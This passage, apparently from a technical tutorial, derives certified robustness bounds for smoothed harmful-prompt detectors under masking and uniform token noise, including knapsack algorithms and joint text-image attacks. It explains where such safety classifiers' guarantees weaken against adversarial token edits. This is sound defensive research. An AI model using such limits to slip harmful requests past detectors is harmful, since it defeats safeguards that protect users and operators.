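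For that clean score of 0.7, flagging "poison" supplies 0.4. The other 0.3 must come from the tied words, whose total clean probability is 0.4, so $\kappa = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. The attacked score is 0.2 from "poison" plus 1 × 0.3 from the tied words, or 0.5. For a clean score of 0.9, "poison", "tea" and "rice" supply 0.8, and the remaining 0.1 is half of the clean probability of "soup". The attacked score is then 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

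Suppose the vocabulary is realistic, one token is changed and the clean score is 0.987. The middle group must then contribute 0.237 of its 0.25, so $\kappa$ is about 0.95. The guaranteed score is 0.237, which matches the masking kernel's to three decimals.

### The shape of the certificate curve

The toy curve plots the guaranteed attacked score on the vertical axis against the clean score on the horizontal axis. It starts at the origin and rises with slope 0.5 to (0.4, 0.2), then with slope 1 to (0.8, 0.6), and then with slope 2 to (1, 1). These slopes are the three likelihood ratios, and the corners are the points that a plain cutoff can reach.

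The pieces of the certificate curve are straight because choosing between two functions at random averages their scores. For example, using the cutoff function with clean score 0.8 with probability 3/4 and the one with clean score 0.4 with probability 1/4 gives a clean score of 0.7. The attacked score is the same mixture of 0.6 and 0.2, which is 0.5. Lehmann and Romano show that if every test, including randomized ones, is plotted by its rejection probabilities under the two hypotheses, the points form a convex set. In the toy case, the 16 possible yes-or-no functions give only 12 distinct points. Randomization fills in the hexagon around them, and the certificate curve is the hexagon's lower boundary.

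Lee and colleagues prove that the curve for discrete noise is continuous and never falls, so the jumps in the cutoff rule do not cause jumps in the guarantee. If the clean score drops slightly, the guaranteed score also drops slightly, though its drop can be much larger than the clean score's where the curve is steep. They also show the curve is strictly increasing if no likelihood ratio is 0, and that it reaches 1 if none is infinite either.

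The uniform kernel meets both of these conditions, but the masking kernel meets neither. For masking with $\beta = 0.25$ and one changed token, the curve is zero up to a clean score of 0.75, then rises with slope 1 to (1, 0.25). Even a detector that flags every noisy copy of the clean text gets a guarantee of only 0.25, because it might pass every copy that shows the attacker's replacement, and adding noise to the clean text never produces such a copy.

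In principle the uniform kernel does better than masking here, because it gives every text some chance of appearing. But for a single changed token at this noise level, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, its curve nearly matches the masking curve until the clean score is within 1.2 millionths of 1, where it rises from 0.25 to 1. Showing with 99% confidence that the clean score is that high would take about 3.7 million noisy copies, all of them flagged, which is impractical.

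### Why nobody flips the coin

Randomized tests have a deservedly poor reputation in applied statistics. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, considers 20 trials with a hypothesized success probability of 0.3 and a test that rejects the hypothesis when there are too few successes. Rejecting at two successes or fewer gives a type I error of 3.5%, and rejecting at three or fewer gives 10.7%. To have an error of exactly 5%, the test must reject at three successes with probability of about 0.20, so two analysts who both observe three successes may reach opposite conclusions. (The notes print a boundary of two successes and a rejection probability of 0.52, which is an off-by-one error.) According to Geyer, statisticians learn this theory in their doctoral courses and then never use it on real data. Lehmann and Romano note that the usual practice is to choose an error level that a nonrandomized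 test can attain exactly.

The objection doesn't apply to a certificate, because nobody runs the test. The function $h^*$ is a hypothetical classifier that the proof compares with the real one. The defender needs only its average output under $Q$, and the coin's bias is just a multiplier in that average. Two people who start from the same clean score, kernel and number of edits will always compute the same bound. Their estimates of the clean score may differ because each draws their own noisy copies, but the confidence bound already covers this sampling error.

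We cannot pick a convenient error level for a certificate, because the level is $1-p_A$, which depends on the detector. Rounding the clean score down to the nearest corner of the curve would weaken the guarantee. In the toy case, it would cut the guaranteed score from 0.5 to 0.2.

Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, proposed a compromise for data analysis that is close to what a certificate does. The analyst keeps the randomized theory and reports the probability of rejection, without drawing the random number. (Someone who uses a randomized confidence interval for the clean score does draw one, so there the objection applies again.)

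Only a detector with graded scores can output 0.75 on a text, so a bound restricted to yes-or-no detectors can be slightly higher. But when a tied group contains an enormous number of texts, each with small probability, a yes-or-no detector can get very close to any fraction of the group by flagging some of its texts and passing others.

### How a continuous input removes the ties

Tocher carried out a randomized test by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and comparing it with the required probability. This number acts as an extra continuous input with the same distribution under both hypotheses. A detector that reads text together with an image already has a continuous input, and Delattre and colleagues show that adding Gaussian noise to the image can make the extra random number unnecessary.

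In their setting, the noise on the text and the noise on the image are independent. The attacker changes some tokens and also shifts the image by a Euclidean distance $r$. Let $u$ again be the position of the noisy image along the direction of the shift, measured from the clean image in units of the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$. The likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two separate ratios:

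$$L(z)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{r\,u}{\sigma}-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For any fixed noisy text $z$, the images that make this product exactly equal to $t$ lie on a hyperplane, where Gaussian noise lands with probability zero. Summing over all possible texts still gives zero. The product therefore has no atoms, so a cutoff without randomization can reach every clean score.

Finding the cutoff comes down to one equation. For a given text, the product is at most $t$ when $u$ is at most $\frac{\sigma}{r}\big(\log t-\log L(z)\big)+\frac{r}{2\sigma}$. Since $u$ is a standard normal variable under the clean distribution, the clean score of the cutoff function is

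$$F(t;r)=\sum_z P(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\big(\log t-\log L(z)\big)+\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ refer to the text alone. Each term multiplies the probability of a noisy text by the chance that the image noise keeps the product at or below $t$. As $t$ grows, $F$ rises continuously and strictly from 0 to 1, so exactly one value $t^*$ gives $F(t^*;r)=p_A$. A computer finds it by repeatedly halving an interval. The guaranteed score is then

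$$\sum_z Q(z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\big(\log t^*-\log L(z)\big)-\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Delattre and colleagues prove that this score never rises as $r$ grows, so we need to check only the largest image shift the attacker may use. For the text, the uniform kernel is symmetric, so again there is only one case to check for each number of edits.

The theorem assumes that the attacked input produces no noisy text that the clean input could not, and the claim that the cutoff is unique also requires every text ratio to be positive. The uniform kernel satisfies both requirements. Under the masking kernel, some noisy texts have a ratio of 0, so every positive cutoff flags them regardless of the image. $F$ then starts at $1-\beta^d$ instead of 0. If the clean score is below that level, no cutoff exists and the guaranteed score is zero.

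Suppose the toy example also includes an image, with $\sigma = r = 1$ and a clean score of 0.9. The unique cutoff is $t^*\approx 2.26$, and the guaranteed score falls from 0.8 to 0.56 because the attacker can now change the image as well as the text. Removing the ties simplifies the calculation but does not strengthen the guarantee, since the text-only bound was already exact with the coin.

The ties disappear only if the attacker shifts the image. At $r = 0$, the image's factor is 1 for every noisy image, so the text ratios are tied as before. For a clean score of 0.7 and a very small shift, the worst-case function almost always flags "poison", almost never flags "soup", and flags "tea" and "rice" when $u$ is below about 0.67. A standard normal variable falls below 0.67 three quarters of the time, so the image noise provides the randomness that the coin provided before.

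### Why separate text and image certificates do not combine

Delattre and colleagues prove that certifying a detector separately against text attacks and image attacks does not, in general, certify it against both at once. In the worst-case function for a joint attack, the image cutoff depends on the noisy text and is stricter when that text strongly suggests an attack.

Their counterexample uses a text channel with two outcomes, one with a likelihood ratio of 1 and the other with a much larger ratio $M$. The optimal rule puts a cutoff on the sum of the text and image log-ratios, so the image cutoff has to be stricter for the second outcome, and no pair of separate cutoffs can reproduce this rule. The first ratio actually has to be slightly below 1, because likelihood ratios average 1 under $P$ when the two inputs can produce the same texts, but the argument still holds.

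The toy example shows the same thing with consistent numbers. At a clean score of 0.9, the worst-case function flags "poison" when $u$ is at most 2.01, "tea" and "rice" when it is at most 1.32, and "soup" only when it is at most 0.62. The bounds for the different attacks are:

| Attack | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.80 |
| Image only | 0.61 |
| Both, joint calculation | 0.56 |

If the threshold is 0.6, the detector passes both separate checks but fails the joint one. This failure can actually occur, because the worst-case function for the joint attack is a possible detector with a clean score of 0.9. Neither attack alone can push that detector's score below 0.6, but the two together lower it to 0.56.

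The separate certificate curves still give a valid joint lower bound if they are applied in sequence. Changing the text first lowers the guaranteed score from 0.9 to 0.8, and then shifting the image lowers it to 0.44. Shifting the image first gives a final bound of 0.41. Both calculations assume that the detector behaves as badly as possible at each step, but one function usually cannot be the worst case for both. Under majority vote, only the joint calculation certifies the toy detector against the combined attack.

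## Computing the bound as a fractional knapsack

The worst-case function flags noisy texts in order of likelihood ratio, lowest first, until their clean probabilities add up to $p_A$. Computing the score it gives the attacked input is a fractional knapsack problem, the problem of filling a fixed capacity at least cost when items may be split. In the formulation of Chen and colleagues, each noisy text $z$ is an item with weight $P(z)$ and cost $Q(z)$. The capacity is the clean score $p_A$, and the output $h(z)$ is the fraction of the item that goes into the knapsack:

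$$\min_{0\le h\le 1}\ \sum_z h(z)\,Q(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z h(z)\,P(z)=p_A$$

The total weight packed is the clean score of $h$, and the total cost is its attacked score.

Unlike in the textbook problem, the knapsack has to be full. Chen and colleagues remark that this requirement does not change the solution. That is true if the weight may instead exceed $p_A$, since extra items never lower the total value. If the weight could fall short of $p_A$, an empty knapsack would minimize the total value and every bound would be zero.

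### The greedy algorithm

The cost of a text per unit of weight is $Q(z)/P(z)$, which is its likelihood ratio $L(z)$. The algorithm buys the cheapest weight first:

1. Discard every text with $P(z)=0$. Such a text fills no capacity and can only add cost.
2. Sort the remaining texts by $L(z)$, lowest first, and set the running weight $W$ and the running cost $C$ to zero.
3. Take the next text. If $W+P(z)\le p_A$, pack all of it, adding $P(z)$ to $W$ and $Q(z)$ to $C$, and repeat this step.
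4. If the text does not fit, pack only the fraction $(p_A-W)/P(z)$. This adds $L(z)\,(p_A-W)$ to $C$ and fills the knapsack.
5. Return $C$, the worst-case score for this attacked input, and compare it with $\tau$.

The exchange argument behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that this procedure is optimal. Splitting an item in step 4 corresponds to randomizing the test's decision on that item.

The algorithm is simple, but the list of items is usually far too long. Under the uniform kernel, the 20-token request has roughly $10^{106}$ noisy texts. Under the masking kernel it has only $2^{20}$, about a million, because each token is either masked or not. A computer can sort that many easily, but at 200 tokens there are $1.6\times10^{60}$. The costs also depend on the attacked input, so each of the trillions of possible two-token attacks needs its own knapsack.

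### Merging texts with the same ratio

Lee and colleagues shorten the list by grouping noisy texts that have the same likelihood ratio. All texts in a group add the same amount to the attacked score per unit of clean score, so only the total amount packed from the group matters. The proof replaces the outputs of any function $h$ within a group with their average, weighted by $P$. This leaves the clean score unchanged, and because $Q$ is a constant multiple of $P$ throughout the group, it leaves the attacked score unchanged too. The minimization therefore only has to choose one number between 0 and 1 for each group.

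To run the greedy algorithm on groups, we need the total weight of each one. For the uniform kernel, Lee and colleagues simplify this by using slightly finer groups than necessary, each containing all texts that differ from the clean text in $u$ positions and from the attacked text in $v$ positions. Every text in a group has the same $P$ and the same $Q$, so the group's weight is the number of texts in it times the probability of one. Since $u$ and $v$ each run from 0 to $N$, there are at most $(N+1)^2$ groups, or 441 for the 20-token request.

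The limit on the number of groups still grows with the square of the input length. Lee and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs, where each of the 150,528 colour values is treated as a token, so the limit is about 22.7 billion. The actual number is much smaller when the attacker changes few values, because $u$ and $v$ can differ by at most $d$, but the computation still took about four days for each noise level and radius. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, it took less than a second.

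### Dropping the unchanged positions

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) showed in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* that most of that work is unnecessary, because the positions the attacker doesn't change can be ignored.

The kernel treats positions independently, so the probability of a noisy text is a product of one factor per position. Write $z_S$ for the part of the noisy text at the $d$ changed positions and $z_U$ for the rest. The clean and attacked texts agree on the rest, so the noise there has the same distribution under both:

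$$P(z)=P_U(z_U)\,P_S(z_S),\qquad Q(z)=P_U(z_U)\,Q_S(z_S)$$

The factor $P_U$ cancels in the likelihood ratio, and it sums to one over all possible $z_U$ when we add up the weight of a group. The full knapsack therefore has the same solution as a knapsack over noisy texts of only $d$ tokens.

This also leaves only $2d+1$ groups, one for each distinct ratio found in the discussion of ties, whatever the text length. The groups need no sorting because the ratio changes in only one direction as the copy contains more of the original tokens and fewer of the attacker's.

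On ImageNet, Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certified accuracies as Lee and colleagues, from 54% at one changed value to 18% at seven, but took 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. The *f*-divergence method of Dvijotham and colleagues took 28 milliseconds and gave only 36% at one changed value, so the exact bound was also faster to compute here. These times cover only the step from clean score to certificate, not sampling the clean score, which takes as long as before.

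For photographs of a fixed size, one could run the four-day computation once and store the result. Prompts vary in length, and Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a method whose running time depends on the length would be impractical for such data. The answer does not depend on $N$, so the algorithm of Lee and colleagues gives the same number when run on a text consisting of just the changed tokens.

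### Why one attack of each size is enough

The knapsack described so far gives the bound for a single attacked input. For the uniform kernel, every attack that changes exactly $d$ tokens gives the same bound, so we need to solve only one knapsack for each $d$. Lee and colleagues prove that these bounds are equal by reducing every case to a standard pair of inputs, and Chen and colleagues prove it by explicitly relabelling positions and tokens.

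Let $x'$ and $x''$ be two attacked texts that each differ from the clean text $x$ in exactly $d$ positions. Choose a reordering $\pi$ of the positions that sends the changed positions of $x'$ to those of $x''$. Then, for each position $i$, choose a relabelling $\phi_i$ of the vocabulary (a one-to-one map from tokens to tokens) with

$$\phi_i(x_i)=x_{\pi(i)},\qquad \phi_i(x'_i)=x''_{\pi(i)}.$$

Such a relabelling always exists, because at a changed position it has to send two different tokens to two different tokens, and at an unchanged position the two conditions are the same. These relabellings define a map $T$ on whole texts, which relabels the token at each position $i$ and moves it to position $\pi(i)$. The map is one-to-one, and it sends $x$ to itself and $x'$ to $x''$.

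Under the uniform kernel, the probability of a noisy text depends only on the number of positions at which it matches the input. $T$ preserves matches, so

$$P(T(z))=P(z),\qquad Q''(T(z))=Q'(z),$$

where $Q'$ and $Q''$ are the noise distributions around $x'$ and $x''$. The two knapsacks contain the same weights and costs under different names. Any packing of one becomes a packing of the other with the same total weight and cost, so their minimum costs are equal.

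For example, let the clean text be "how to poison soup". One attacker changes it to "how to season soup" and another changes it to "where to poison soup". The map swaps the words in the first and third positions and replaces them as it does so. Moving from third to first, "poison" becomes "how" and "season" becomes "where". Moving from first to third, "how" becomes "poison". If the map leaves all other words as they are, it turns the noisy text "how to season rice" into "where to poison rice". Both noisy texts match the clean text in two positions. The first matches "how to season soup" in three positions, and the second matches "where to poison soup" in three.

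The same proof works for the masking kernel if the relabellings keep the mask symbol fixed. It fails for noise that treats some tokens differently from others, such as noise that replaces words only with their synonyms.

Chen and colleagues stress that this symmetry applies to the relaxed problem, in which the detector may be any function. A real detector's score probably falls much further when "poison" changes than when "to" does, but the certificate must hold even for a detector that relies on whichever words the attacker picks.

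A certificate of radius $d$ must also cover attacks with fewer than $d$ changes, but these need no separate check. The candidate functions for $d$ changes include those that ignore one of the changed positions, and minimizing over only those functions is the same as solving the problem for $d-1$ changes. The bound for $d$ changes therefore cannot be higher than the bound for $d-1$.

As a result, the bound depends only on the clean score, $d$ and the kernel's settings. For each $d$, Lee and colleagues compute in advance the lowest clean score at which the bound reaches the threshold, so certifying a new input only requires comparing its clean score with a table of these values.

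### The formula for masking

For the masking kernel, the knapsack has only two kinds of item. Copies that hide all $d$ changed positions have a ratio of 1 and a total weight of $\beta^d$. All other copies of the clean text, with a total weight of $1-\beta^d$, show at least one token that the attacker replaced. The attacked text cannot produce them, so they add nothing to the bound.

The greedy algorithm packs the free items first. If $p_A\le 1-\beta^d$, they fill the knapsack and the bound is zero. Otherwise, the remaining weight costs one unit of attacked score per unit of clean score:

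$$p_{adv}=\max\big(0,\ p_A-(1-\beta^d)\big)$$

This agrees with the bound from the direct masking argument.

Setting $p_{adv}\ge\tau$ for a positive threshold gives $\beta^d\ge 1-p_A+\tau$. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality when we divide by $\log\beta$, which is negative, so the certified radius is

$$d_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1-p_A+\tau)}{\log\beta}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the clean score is itself below $\tau$, the formula gives a negative number and there is nothing to certify.

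With $\beta=0.9$, a clean score of 0.95 and a majority vote ($\tau=0.5$), $\log 0.55/\log 0.9$ is about 5.67, so the certified radius is five tokens. The table shows the bound on either side of that radius and the clean score each radius requires.

| Changed tokens $d$ | Weight of texts with ratio 1 | Bound at $p_A=0.95$ | Clean score needed for $\tau=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.606 | 0.844 |
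| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.481 | 0.969 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.428 | impossible |

At seven tokens, even a perfect clean score gives a bound below one half. In general, the radius under masking cannot exceed $\log\tau/\log\beta$, however good the detector is.

At a fixed clean score, a larger $\beta$ always gives a larger bound, but heavier masking also lowers the highest clean score a usable detector can reach. At $\beta=0.9$, a 20-token request keeps two visible tokens on average, and about 12% of its copies are fully masked. Any usable detector should pass a fully masked text, and one that does cannot have a clean score above 0.88 on this request. A clean score of 0.95 is possible only if the request has at least 29 tokens, and even then the detector would have to flag nearly every copy that shows any token.

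### The groups of the uniform kernel

For the uniform kernel, let $s=\beta/(|V|-1)$ be the probability that the noise replaces a token with one particular other token. Among the $d$ positions the attacker changed, let $i$ be the number where the noisy copy differs from the clean text, and $j$ the number where it differs from the attacked text. The copy then has the original token in $d-i$ of these positions, the attacker's token in $d-j$, and some other token in the remaining $i+j-d$.

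To count the texts in this group, first choose which $i$ positions differ from the clean text, then which $d-j$ of those show the attacker's token. Each remaining position can hold any of $|V|-2$ tokens. Every text in the group has clean probability $s^i(1-\beta)^{d-i}$, so the group's total weight is

$$v(i,j)=\binom{d}{i}\binom{i}{d-j}\,(|V|-2)^{\,i+j-d}\;s^{i}\,(1-\beta)^{d-i}.$$

The attacked probability of each text is $s^j(1-\beta)^{d-j}$. Dividing one by the other gives the group's likelihood ratio,

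$$\left(\frac{s}{1-\beta}\right)^{j-i}.$$

A small case can be worked by hand. Take the four-word vocabulary from the discussion of ties, with $\beta=0.6$, and let the attacker change two tokens. The noise keeps a token with probability 0.4 and turns it into each of the other three with probability 0.2. The 16 possible noisy texts fall into six groups:

| What the two positions show | $(i,j)$ | Texts | Weight $v(i,j)$ | Cost | Ratio |
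|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both originals | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| One original, one third token | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| One original, one attacker's token | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Two third tokens | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| One attacker's token, one third token | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Both attacker's tokens | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4 |

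The weights and the costs each sum to 1, as they should. Two groups share a ratio of 1, so there are $2d+1=5$ distinct ratios.

Let the clean score be 0.9. The first four groups fit whole, with a total weight of 0.80 and a total cost of 0.52. The remaining 0.10 of weight is five eighths of the next group. At a ratio of 2, this adds 0.20 to the cost, so the bound is 0.72. Masking with the same $\beta$ and clean score guarantees only $0.9-(1-0.36)=0.26$.

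The greedy algorithm also handles classification into more than two classes. Bojchevski and colleagues first fill the knapsack for the leading class, starting with the texts that have the lowest ratio of attacked to clean probability, which gives the lowest score the class could have under attack. They then run the algorithm again for the strongest rival class, starting with the highest ratios, to get the highest score it could have. Suppose that in the example the leading class has a clean score of 0.6 and no rival has more than 0.05. Under attack, the leading class then keeps at least 0.32 and a rival can reach at most 0.18, so the prediction cannot change, although it would fail a test that requires the leading class to keep more than half.

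For the uniform kernel, Chen and colleagues prove that if a clean score of $p$ guarantees an attacked score of $q$, then a clean score of $1-q$ guarantees $1-p$. This holds because swapping the original token with the attacker's at every changed position exchanges $P$ and $Q$, and swapping the two verdicts then turns the worst case for one clean score into the worst case for the other. The lowest clean score that guarantees an attacked score of at least $\tau$ is therefore one minus the bound at a clean score of $1-\tau$. In the example, a clean score of 0.5 guarantees 0.22, so a majority vote survives two changes if the clean score is at least 0.78. Masking lacks this property because its clean and attacked inputs can each produce texts that the other cannot.

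### Exact arithmetic for large counts

The numbers in these formulas can be too extreme for standard floating-point arithmetic, which covers magnitudes from about $10^{-308}$ to $10^{308}$. For a 100-token text with a vocabulary of 201,088, $\beta=0.25$ and all positions kept, as Lee and colleagues do, around $10^{530}$ noisy texts differ from the clean text at every position, and each has a probability of around $10^{-590}$. A program would store the count as infinity and the probability as zero, although their product, about $6\times10^{-61}$, is well within range.

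The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, but Lee and colleagues reject it because the rounding errors become impossible to control, and a certificate is supposed to be a proof. Instead, they use integers of unlimited size. If $\beta$ is a whole number of hundredths, multiplying the probabilities at each position by $100(|V|-1)$ makes them all integers, so their sums and products can be computed exactly.

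In the small example, measured in fiftieths, the five distinct ratios have weights 8, 16, 16, 8 and 2 and costs 2, 8, 16, 16 and 8. The capacity is 45. The first three groups fill 40 units at a cost of 26. Five of the fourth group's eight units fill the rest and add 10 to the cost. The total cost is 36 fiftieths, or exactly 0.72.

The split item can require a division with no exact decimal result, so some rounding is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues round up the clean score that an input needs to be certified, to 20 decimal places. Rounding up can make a borderline input miss its certificate, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

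Dropping the unchanged positions removes most of the difficulty when $d$ is small. We can also avoid the huge counts by combining the choice of third token with its probability, since $(|V|-2)\,s=\beta-s$:

$$v(i,j)=\frac{d!}{(d-i)!\,(d-j)!\,(i+j-d)!}\,(1-\beta)^{d-i}\,s^{\,d-j}\,(\beta-s)^{\,i+j-d}$$

This is the multinomial distribution, which describes $d$ independent draws with three possible outcomes each. Bojchevski and colleagues still use a library for high-precision arithmetic, which is a sensible precaution when the bound is close to the threshold.

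### Why uniform noise is never worse at the same clean score

The gap between 0.72 and 0.26 arises because masks, unlike wrong words, show where the noise struck.

Chen and colleagues make this precise by showing that uniform noise is masking followed by further noise. Start with a masked copy and do two things:

- Replace each mask by a token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary.
- Keep each visible token with probability $1-s/(1-\beta)$, and otherwise replace it by a token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary.

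A fresh draw happens with probability $\beta+s$, so the chance of ending up with one particular wrong token is $(\beta+s)/|V|$. Since $\beta=(|V|-1)\,s$, this equals $s$, as the uniform kernel requires. In the four-word example, the second step keeps half of the visible tokens.

Let $f$ be any function of uniform copies, and let $h$ give each masked copy the average of $f$ after the further noise. Then $h$ also has values between 0 and 1, and it has the same clean and attacked scores as $f$. Every pair of scores possible under uniform noise is therefore possible under masking too, so the minimum under masking cannot be higher. In terms of hypothesis testing, the second round of noise does not depend on which input the text came from, so it cannot help an observer tell the two inputs apart.

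The construction needs $1-s/(1-\beta)$ to be a probability, so $s\le 1-\beta$, or equivalently $\beta\le 1-1/|V|$. At this limit, a uniform copy is pure random text, with the same distribution for every input. Above it, the noise makes the original token less likely than any particular substitute, and the masking bound can be higher than the uniform bound. Chen and colleagues give an example with one changed token, $\beta=0.9$ and a clean score of 0.5. The uniform bound is 0.15 for a vocabulary of three tokens and 0.30 for four, while the masking bound is 0.40. With a realistic vocabulary, the limit on $\beta$ is above 0.99999, so it doesn't exclude any value that anyone would use.

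A large vocabulary also removes nearly all of uniform noise's advantage. When there are many tokens to draw from, a random substitute is almost never the original or the attacker's token. Someone who compares the copy with the two inputs can then see where the noise struck, just as if it had left a mask. For two changed tokens, $\beta=0.6$ and a clean score of 0.9, the bounds are:

| Kernel | Vocabulary size | Bound |
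|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4 | 0.720 |
| Uniform | 10 | 0.389 |
| Uniform | 100 | 0.272 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.261 |
| Masking | any | 0.260 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the uniform bound converges to the masking bound for every fixed clean score below 1.

They also compared the two kernels at the same clean scores with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the safety threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The certified radii agreed in eleven of the twelve combinations of six clean scores and two noise levels. The exception was $\beta=0.25$ with a clean score of 0.93754, where uniform noise certified two tokens and masking certified one. At this setting, masking needs a clean score of 0.937546 to certify two tokens and uniform noise needs about 0.00001 less, so 0.93754 is high enough only for uniform noise.

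### Why equal clean scores are a strong condition

The theorem compares two bounds at the same $p_A$, but switching kernels also changes the detector's input, which can change $p_A$. Chen and colleagues use a language model to reconstruct each noisy text before passing it to the detector, and the reconstruction can succeed more often for one kind of noise than for the other.

The best clean score achievable under masking is at least as high as the best under uniform noise. Any detector built for uniform copies can get the same clean score on masked copies if the operator first applies the further noise described above. The operator can't do the reverse, because a uniform copy doesn't show which tokens were masked.

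With realistic vocabularies, a tiny difference in clean score decides which kernel gives the higher bound. For two changed tokens, $\beta=0.1$ and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform noise raises the bound by about 0.000004 over masking at the same clean score, provided the masking bound is above zero and the clean score isn't within a few millionths of 1. In the tests by Chen and colleagues at this noise level, with three detectors and 50 harmful prompts each, the average lower bound on the clean score was 0.951 under masking and 0.945 under uniform noise. That difference of 0.006 is more than a thousand times larger than the gain from uniform noise at equal clean scores. The choice of kernel should therefore depend on which kind of noisy text the detector classifies better.

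## Yes-or-no classifiers and the 0-1 knapsack

If we know the base classifier answers only "harmful" or "harmless", we can rule out the split item in the fractional knapsack, and the certificate may guarantee a higher score. But for texts of realistic length, the gain is negligible and solving the 0-1 knapsack exactly is infeasible.

### Items that cannot be split

For a yes-or-no base classifier, Chen and colleagues replace the fractional problem with a 0-1 knapsack, where the solver must take each item whole or leave it:

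$$\min_h\ \sum_z h(z)\,Q(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z h(z)\,P(z)\ \ge\ \underline{p_A},\qquad h(z)\in\{0,1\}$$

Here $\underline{p_A}$ is the lower confidence bound on the clean score. The constraint is an inequality because a yes-or-no detector can reach only certain clean scores, and the confidence bound usually falls between two of them.

In the one-token example, where the attacker replaces "poison" with "soup", the reachable clean scores are the multiples of 0.2. If the lower bound is 0.7, the true clean score must be at least 0.8. Among yes-or-no classifiers that reach this score, the lowest attacked score is 0.6, which comes from flagging "poison", "tea" and "rice". The fractional bound is 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.55, the detector is certified only if we use the fact that it answers yes or no.

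We can also choose which texts the detector passes. Their total clean probability can be at most $1-\underline{p_A}$, here 0.3, and the worst choice has the highest total attacked probability. Here that choice is "soup" alone, which has a clean probability of 0.2 and an attacked probability of 0.4. Adding any other text would exceed the limit, so the attacked score is again $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. This is the textbook 0-1 knapsack problem with capacity $1-\underline{p_A}$, and it is also the search for the most powerful test without randomization.

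The size of the gain depends on the clean score. At exactly 0.8, both bounds are 0.6. Just above 0.8, a yes-or-no detector has to flag all four words, so its bound jumps to 1 while the fractional bound barely changes. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues called the 0-1 bound strictly better than the fractional one. In the November 2026 version, they claim only that it is no weaker, which is correct.

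### A table of reachable scores

The greedy algorithm can fail when texts can't be split, because a text with a worse likelihood ratio may fit the remaining space better. Chen and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves the problem for the first few texts and extends the answer one text at a time.

Number the noisy texts $z_1,\dots,z_m$. Let $C_i(w)$ be the lowest attacked score of any yes-or-no function that flags only texts among the first $i$ and has a clean score of exactly $w$. Start with $C_0(0)=0$ and treat every other score as unreachable, with infinite cost. Each new text offers two options, leaving it or flagging it:

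$$C_i(w)=\min\big\{\,C_{i-1}(w),\ \ C_{i-1}(w-P(z_i))+Q(z_i)\,\big\}$$

Every function either flags $z_i$ or doesn't, so row $i$ is correct if row $i-1$ is. After the last text is processed, the bound is the smallest $C_m(w)$ over all reachable $w\ge\underline{p_A}$.

For the one-token example, the table fills up as follows. A dash marks a clean score that the words considered so far cannot produce.

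| Words considered | $w=0$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 0 | – | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| poison, tea | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – |
| poison, tea, rice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| all four | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

With a lower bound of 0.7, only the last two columns qualify, and the smaller entry is 0.6.

The method saves work when many functions share a clean score. Here the 16 functions need only six columns. The running time is proportional to the number of texts times the number of reachable scores. The memory is proportional to the number of reachable scores, since each row depends only on the one before it. The number of texts and the number of reachable scores can both grow exponentially with the length of the text. Even with this four-word vocabulary, a 20-token text has about $10^{12}$ noisy copies and $10^{14}$ reachable scores,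 so the table would take around $10^{26}$ steps. If no two sets of texts have the same clean probability, the table has at least as many entries as there are functions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the program is impractical at the scale of language models.

### Why the gain disappears in longer texts

Suppose the text also has a second token, which gets the same noise but which the attacker leaves alone. The clean text is now "poison rice" and the attacked text is "soup rice". Each of the 16 noisy texts has a clean probability of 0.16, 0.08 or 0.04, so the reachable clean scores become the multiples of 0.04. The smallest one that is at least 0.7 is 0.72.

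A detector could flag every text that begins with "poison", "tea" or "rice", except "tea rice". The excluded text has a probability of 0.08 under both distributions, so the clean score is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 and the attacked score is 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52. No yes-or-no function with a clean score of 0.72 has a lower attacked score, because the fractional bound at 0.72 is also 0.52. The attack is the same, but the certificate at a threshold of 0.55 no longer holds because 0.52 is below the threshold.

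Further unchanged tokens shrink the gain by a factor of five each:

| Unchanged tokens | Gap between reachable clean scores | 0-1 bound | Fractional bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.504 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.5008 | 0.5 |

We can bound the gain for any kernel without solving the 0-1 problem. The greedy algorithm, run on individual noisy texts, splits at most one text, $z$. Flagging all of $z$ gives a yes-or-no function whose clean score is high enough and whose attacked score exceeds the fractional bound by less than $Q(z)$, the attacked probability of $z$. The gain is therefore less than $Q(z)$.

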